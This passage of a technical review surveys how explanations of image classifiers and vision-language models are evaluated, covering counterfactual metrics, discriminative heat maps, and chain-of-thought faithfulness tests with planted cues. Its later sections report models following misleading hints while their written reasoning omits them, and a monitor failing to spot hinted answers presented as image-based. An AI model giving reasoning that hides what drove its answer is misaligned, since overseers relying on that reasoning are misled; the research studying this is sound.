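The changes in smile have a correlation of 0.71 with the changes in lipstick and 0 with the changes in glasses. If the corresponding correlations in the labels are 0.40 and −0.10, CD is 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41. A method that changed only the smile would score 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, if an attribute that never changes counts as uncorrelated.

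But if the classifier doesn't use lipstick or glasses, the method that changed only the smile is the faithful one, and it gets the worse score. CD compares the explanation with the dataset, so it has the same flaw as ROAR and the data-based masks.

Cohen and colleagues found that this matters in practice when they generated counterfactuals for one face classifier and measured how much the outputs of other classifiers changed. "Male" and "big nose" correlate strongly in the CelebA labels, but the counterfactuals gave little sign that the classifiers use this correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" showed the reverse pattern. A method that correctly revealed either pattern would score worse on CD.

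DiME scored 2.30 and the longer-running DiVE 2.36, a tiny difference for a sum over about 40 attributes. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced ACE, and *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which introduced FastDiME, still report the score. *MaskDiME* (2026) describes it as a check that changes "stay consistent with training-data correlations". That description is accurate, but it means the score measures plausibility.

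Cohen and colleagues also built a classifier known to rely on eyebrows, by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to that of a smile classifier. For one face, they divided the change in the eyebrow classifier's output by the change in the output of the classifier they were explaining. The ratio was 0.01 for the original smile classifier and 0.97 for the combined one, so the counterfactual clearly revealed the planted cue. Because the eyebrow classifier's output was weighted by 0.3, it accounted for only about 29% of the change in the combined output, not 97%.

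### A smiling tag, a square and two hospitals

Bender and colleagues planted correlations in three datasets:

- In CelebA, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner, so that its presence correlated with smiling.
- Square is a synthetic dataset in which only four things vary: the brightness of a small square, its horizontal and vertical position, and the brightness of the background. The class depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness correlates with it and is easier to learn.
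- In a subset of Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

They compared ACE, DiME and FastDiME with their own method, SCE. Like the others, SCE uses a diffusion model, but it follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier. It also restores the original pixels where changes are small and blocks changes that an earlier counterfactual already used.

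The table gives four measures, in percent. "Flipped" is the share of attempts that changed the classifier's decision. "Also flips a copy" is the share of those successes that also changed the decision of a second network trained to imitate the classifier, which helps to rule out adversarial examples. The dominant rate is how often the counterfactual changed the dominant feature (for instance, the one covering more pixels), divided by how often that feature actually outweighed its competitor. The gain is the relative drop in the classifier's error rate on images without the planted correlation, after a simulated user with perfect knowledge corrects the counterfactuals' labels and the classifier is retrained on them. For example, a drop from 40% to 12% is a gain of 70%.

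| Dataset (all ResNet-18) | Method | Flipped | Also flips a copy | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
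| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

DiME flipped 88.5% of decisions on the tagged faces, but only one in eight of those changes affected the copy, so most were probably quirks of one network's weights. SCE looks far better, although the copy test favours it somewhat because SCE already searches with an imitation of the classifier. The gain does not have this bias, and SCE's was the highest on all three datasets. Its lead over FastDiME on the hospital data was small, and with a vision transformer its gain on the tagged faces fell to 30.9%.

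Delzer and Bender later found that retraining on counterfactuals was the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared. Bender co-wrote both studies, so this is not independent confirmation.

The results also show that faithfulness and usefulness for repair do not always go together. FastDiME had a better dominant rate than SCE on the tagged faces, but its gain was about an eighth as large. The study does not report results for a network that had seen the tag and learned to ignore it, so it is unclear whether SCE would leave the tag unchanged in that case.

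### Heat maps from pairs of images

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) turn a counterfactual into a heat map in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. For each pair of classes, they train a cycle-GAN to translate images of one class into the other. They keep only the translations that the classifier scores at least 0.8 for the new class. An attribution method then compares the real image with its counterfactual instead of with a black or grey baseline. Integrated Gradients, for example, follows the path from the real image to the counterfactual and uses the score for the counterfactual's class.

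The researchers test a map by copying its highest-ranked pixels from the real image into the counterfactual and measuring how much the score for the original class recovers. The DAC score is the area under the curve of this recovery against the size of the copied region, so a map does well if copying a small region restores the original classification.

They designed two datasets to be difficult for ordinary maps. In Disc-A, the class is whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B, each image contains two of three shapes, and the class is the missing shape. A third dataset has microscope images of fruit fly synapses, classified by the neurotransmitter they release, which human experts can't identify by eye.

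| Dataset | Integrated Gradients, ordinary | With counterfactual | Grad-CAM, ordinary | With counterfactual | Pixel difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc-A | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

In a picture with three triangles, each triangle matters to the parity, so a faithful ordinary map could mark all three. The discriminative map can mark just the triangle whose removal made the number even, because it shows which pixels distinguish the image from one particular counterfactual. In Disc-B, an ordinary map has no disc to mark in a picture without discs, but if the counterfactual turns the squares into discs, the discriminative map can mark where that happened. The joint effective region instead accounts for a missing feature by including every place where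 it could have been.

The pixel difference results weaken the case for these maps. This method subtracts one image from the other and uses the classifier only for the initial selection of pairs, but it matches Integrated Gradients on both shape datasets, so most of the improvement there comes from the generator. The classifier's gradients add more on the synapses, where the best method, a counterfactual version of DeepLIFT, reached 0.79 compared with 0.63 for the pixel difference.

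Those gradients should matter most when a spurious cue is present. If a tag predicts the class, the cycle-GAN will probably add or remove it whether or not the classifier uses it. The pixel difference would then mark the tag, but Integrated Gradients would give it zero attribution if the classifier ignored it completely. Eckstein and colleagues did not test this. Their approach also needs a cycle-GAN for every pair of classes, and discarding failed translations may bias the results.

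### Enough to flip a decision

The main objection to counterfactuals is that a change can flip a decision without involving the cue that led to the original decision. In one of SCE's examples, adding a black outline around a face changed the classifier's answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" without altering the mouth. The classifier is therefore sensitive to the outline, but the original photograph had no outline, and its smile may well have been the reason for the original answer. Sixt and colleagues had also found that changes to irrelevant attributes flipped a few percent of the decisions about Peeky and Stretchy.

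Searching for the smallest change also biases counterfactuals toward features that cover few pixels. Suppose a classifier labels a face "smiling" when its score exceeds 3.5, and a face gets 3 points for the smile and 1 for a tag. Removing either flips the decision. If the tag covers fewer pixels, the counterfactual removes the tag, although the smile contributed three times as much to the score.

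Generating several different counterfactuals helps, because a later one may change the smile even if the first doesn't. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does this for a hair-colour classifier, producing separate images that each change one attribute. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each face attribute separate scores for how necessary and how sufficient it is for the classifier's output. In the example with the tag, the smile and the tag are each necessary but not sufficient, which a single altered image can't show.

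Planted tags would allow a stricter test, because researchers can remove only the tag from each face and see which decisions depend on it. The dominant rate is similar but compares totals across faces. If the tag outweighed the smile in half of the faces and a method changed the tag only in the other half, its dominant rate would still be 100%.

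## Written reasoning of vision-language models given misleading cues

Planted cues can also test written explanations. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, and many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a planted cue changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should give the cue as a reason.

The test was first used on text-only models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked an answer favoured by a reordering of the options, but their reasoning never mentioned the reordering. Most later versions of the test also put the cue in a question to an already trained model, without altering the training data. They still check whether the model relies on the cue and compare the result with its explanation.

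### Accuracy gap and articulation rate

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the test to images. They wrote two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer. The accuracy gap, which is the model's accuracy on the first version minus its accuracy on the second, serves as the reliance check because it uses only the answers.

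The articulation rate is the share of explanations that give the cue as a reason, counted over the pairs in which the model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. Another model, GPT-4.1, classified each explanation by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned it without relying on it, or left it out. Only explanations that relied on the cue count toward the rate.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

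| | Right with misleading cue | Wrong with misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right with helpful cue | 54 | 26 |
| Wrong with helpful cue | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy is 80% with the helpful cue and 60% with the misleading one, a gap of 20 percentage points. The researchers used McNemar's test for paired questions, and here it gives (26 − 6)² / (26 + 6) = 12.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The model followed the cue in 26 pairs, which have 52 explanations. If 13 of these give the cue as a reason, the articulation rate is 25%.

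Even a perfectly faithful model might not reach 100%. Six answers changed against the cue, so some of the 26 probably also changed for unrelated reasons. A model that can answer from the picture alone doesn't need the helpful cue, so an explanation that omits it may be correct.

### Hints, asterisks and thick boxes

The researchers used 100 questions asking which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. A coloured box marks each object. There were three text cues and three similar image cues:

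| Text cue | Image cue |
|---|---|
| "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Order of the options | Left or right position of the objects |

Models answered with no worked examples, with 25 ordinary examples, or with 25 examples in which the cue always favoured the right answer. The examples for text cues did not include images. The researchers did not test many of the open models, which handle multiple images poorly, on examples with image cues.

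Of the twelve models compared, six had ordinary instruction training, two had learned to reason from curated examples, and four (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) had learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The reinforcement-learning models had much higher articulation rates and smaller accuracy gaps than the others, whose articulation rates were effectively zero however large the gap. But even in their written reasoning, image cues appeared as a reason less often than text cues, and the box's thickness and the object's position were hardly ever mentioned. Examples with a consistent cue widened these models' accuracy gap without raising their articulation rate.

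The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, maker and training data. For o4-mini, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison of two language models built on the same base model, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised training. The two mentioned their biases in loan decisions at nearly the same rate. The advantage may therefore be limited to conspicuous, artificial cues, though this second comparison involved no images.

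Some explanations argued for the right answer and then abruptly gave the one that the cue favoured. This inconsistency could alert a reader to a problem even if the text never mentions the cue, but it was less common with image cues.

### Birds' surroundings and the gender of blonds

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested two correlations that were already in the datasets. In Waterbirds, the surroundings may or may not match the type of bird. In the CelebA portraits, blond hair is more common among women. The table shows five of the twelve models.

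| Model | Waterbirds, matching | Waterbirds, mismatched | Surroundings given as reason | CelebA, matching | CelebA, mismatched | Gender given as reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97% | 49% | 41% | 94% | 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 75% | 88% | 92% | 82% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 87% | 0% |

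The advantage of reinforcement learning disappears on Waterbirds, where LLaVA-CoT, which learned from curated examples, gave the surroundings as a reason most often. The rate at which a model gives this reason is also a weak indicator of how much it relies on the surroundings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of 7 points and a rate of 70%, while Llama had a gap of 48 points and a rate of 41%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models' written reasons mention cues that seem reasonable to use. For example, surroundings are a sensible clue to a bird's type, but gender is a poor reason for predicting someone's hair colour. The researchers concede that they have no theory to explain why models treat the two cues differently.

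The zeros in the CelebA result are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear. The matching and mismatched portraits show different people, so the accuracy gap may arise partly because blond men's hair is harder to classify. One model, VLM-R1, was more accurate on the mismatched portraits. Changing only the apparent gender in each portrait, as counterfactual methods try to do, would better test whether the models rely on gender.

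### Fewer silent errors, but more errors

A model can mention a cue in its explanation and still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested whether models that acknowledge cues more often also resist them better. They asked four open models about the colours of polygons and of recoloured objects in photographs from the COCO dataset. Image cues marked a wrong option as correct, and text cues suggested the same option in writing.

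The researchers kept only scenes for which a model had answered correctly without cues. They counted a targeted error when the model chose the wrong option that the cue pointed to, and a silent failure when it made that error and its explanation mentioned no cue.

| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors, image cue | Targeted errors, both cues | Silent failures, image cue | Silent failures, both cues |
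|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 49 | 40 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| COCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 | 57 | 19 | 49 or 50 |
| COCO, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| COCO, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| COCO, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 | 24 | 7 | 23 |

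In the main comparison, which tested Qwen2.5-VL on polygons, adding the text cue raised targeted errors from 88% to 98% and cut silent failures from 80% to 12%. Someone who tracked only silent failures would think the model had improved. On COCO, both kinds of error became more common for all four models.

A single acknowledgment score can also hide the fact that an explanation omitted one of two cues. Qwen2.5-VL made 49 targeted errors on polygons with both cues, and its explanations mentioned only the text cue in 35 cases, only the image cue in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. This agrees with the 2025 finding that image cues go unmentioned more often, although the two cues may also differ in strength.

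Asking the model to describe the evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, it reduced Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures from 6 to 0 but left its targeted errors at 39. On COCO, targeted errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

The main comparison is a good counterexample to the idea that more acknowledgment means more resistance, but it doesn't establish a general rule. The researchers chose it after the fact, and the rise in errors is no longer statistically significant once they correct for all 24 contrasts. They also count an explanation that rejects a cue as acknowledging it, so their rates can't be compared with the 2025 articulation rates.

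In both studies, the judge already knew which cue to look for in the explanations. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) also tested a judge without that knowledge, much like an engineer who doesn't know which cue to look for. The study put maths problems entirely inside images and added misleading hints as text. A monitor model then read the reasoning. In the first task, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether one had influenced the reasoning. In the second, it was told nothing about hints and judged only whether the answer came mainly from the image or the text. With explanations from models trained to reason, the second task was harder than the first, because these long explanations often presented the hinted answer as if it came from the image.

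### Cues in the training data

Only two of the studies changed a model's training data. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict people's ratings of image quality. They added a text cue to each question. In correlated training, one version of the cue appeared with highly rated images and the other with poorly rated ones about 90% of the time. They trained control models with the same cues in shuffled order. At test time, they kept or reversed the pairing and measured the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings.

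| Cue | Correlated training, same pairing | Correlated training, reversed | Control, same pairing | Control, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 0.819 |
| Neutral sentence, written eight times or once | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| "Good" or "bad" image source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.823 | 0.819 |

This is a strong, properly controlled test of whether models rely on a cue, and it shows that they can learn even a meaningless one. But the cue is textual, and the paper's main text doesn't report whether the models' written reasoning mentions it.

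Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, planted a shortcut in training images. Their models answer questions such as whether a grid contains a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon. In one training set, red circles appear only in the right places, so the model can ignore the words "left of". In the other, they also appear in the wrong places, so the model has to check their position. Widely used attribution methods failed to distinguish the models trained on the two sets. The study did not test written reasoning.

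| Cue | Where it is | Did the researchers alter training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, asterisks and option order (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | Question text, and sometimes the text of worked examples | No |
| Written hints, thick boxes and object position (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | Test image, and example images for some models | No |
| Surroundings and gender (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | Test image, with a correlation that models may have learned earlier | No |
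| Marks and suggestions (Rahimiakbar and colleagues) | Test image and question text | No |
| Quality cues (Li and colleagues) | Question text in training and testing | Yes, the text |
| Objects only in the right places (Belsare and colleagues) | Training images | Yes, the images |

Worked examples in a prompt can influence a model's answer without changing its weights, so they don't reproduce the manipulated-dataset design. Balasubramanian and colleagues list the lack of controlled experiments with biased training data as a limitation. No published study appears to have trained a vision-language model on images with a planted visual cue and then checked whether its written reasoning mentions that cue.

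### CAuSE and the reason after "because"

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate explainer for classifiers that combine images and text but produce only a label. The explainer passes the classifier's internal representation to GPT-2, a small language model, which writes a sentence. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to recover the original prediction from GPT-2's output.

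The training combines four losses. The first trains GPT-2 to imitate human explanations, and the second makes the copy's prediction match the classifier's. The third keeps the outputs of the classifier and the copy matching when some internal values in both are replaced with values from another input. The fourth keeps their weights similar. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer has the same causal structure as the classifier if the copy becomes identical, under their definition, to the original layers.

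This doesn't show that the sentence gives the real reason. The copy receives GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the sentence, rather than the finished sentence. These scores could encode the prediction whatever reason the sentence gives, much as a mask can encode a class. GPT-2 also learns from human explanations, so a tag that nobody mentions poses the same problem for its sentences as for the bird sentences trained to reveal the class.

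The paper's faithfulness scores also compare predictions, not reasons, so a sentence with the right answer and the wrong reason would score just as well. On questions about photographs, CAuSE's agreement with a classifier called VisualBERT was 87.8%, compared with 87.5% for an explainer trained only on human sentences. A stricter score, based on changing the internal representation until the prediction changes, rose from 11.4 to 40.2, which is a real improvement in imitating the classifier.

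In one example, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on, and CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a shortcut, but "yes because of the dark clouds" would match the output equally well. Converting photographs of clear skies to black and white would help test the stated reason. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) automates this kind of test by editing the visual concepts mentioned in an explanation. It found substantial faithfulness gaps across 120 examples, but this method can't detect a cue that the explanation leaves out.

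### A cue that acts before the text

A cue may also affect how the model perceives the image, before it writes any reasoning. A thicker box around a pillow might cause the vision encoder, which converts the picture into numbers, to represent the pillow as closer. The sentence "the pillow looks closer" would then accurately describe what the later parts of the model received.

*SpurLens* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder and found accuracy gaps about as large as those of a complete vision-language model. The gaps for individual classes correlated only weakly (0.25), so the encoder is probably only partly responsible. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that 18 models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, though models trained to reason benefited from further steps on maths problems.

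The image can also affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. Li and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different image. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.601 to 0.053 for the untrained 7B model, but only from 0.931 to 0.920 after one form of reinforcement learning.

An explanation that omits the cue can still contain reasoning that affects the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) examined language models' explanations that had failed the cue test. For one small Llama model, at least half of the explanations that could be evaluated contained a step that passed another faithfulness test, which makes the model unlearn the step and checks whether the answer changes.

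An explanation that omits the thick box is unfaithful if the box changed the answer, whatever caused the omission, but the cause matters for fixing it. Rewarding a model for mentioning cues can't help much if information about the box never reaches the part that writes the text. Rahimiakbar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mark the model failed to perceive from one it perceived but did not report. Asking the model separately whether the mark is there would help distinguish the two cases.
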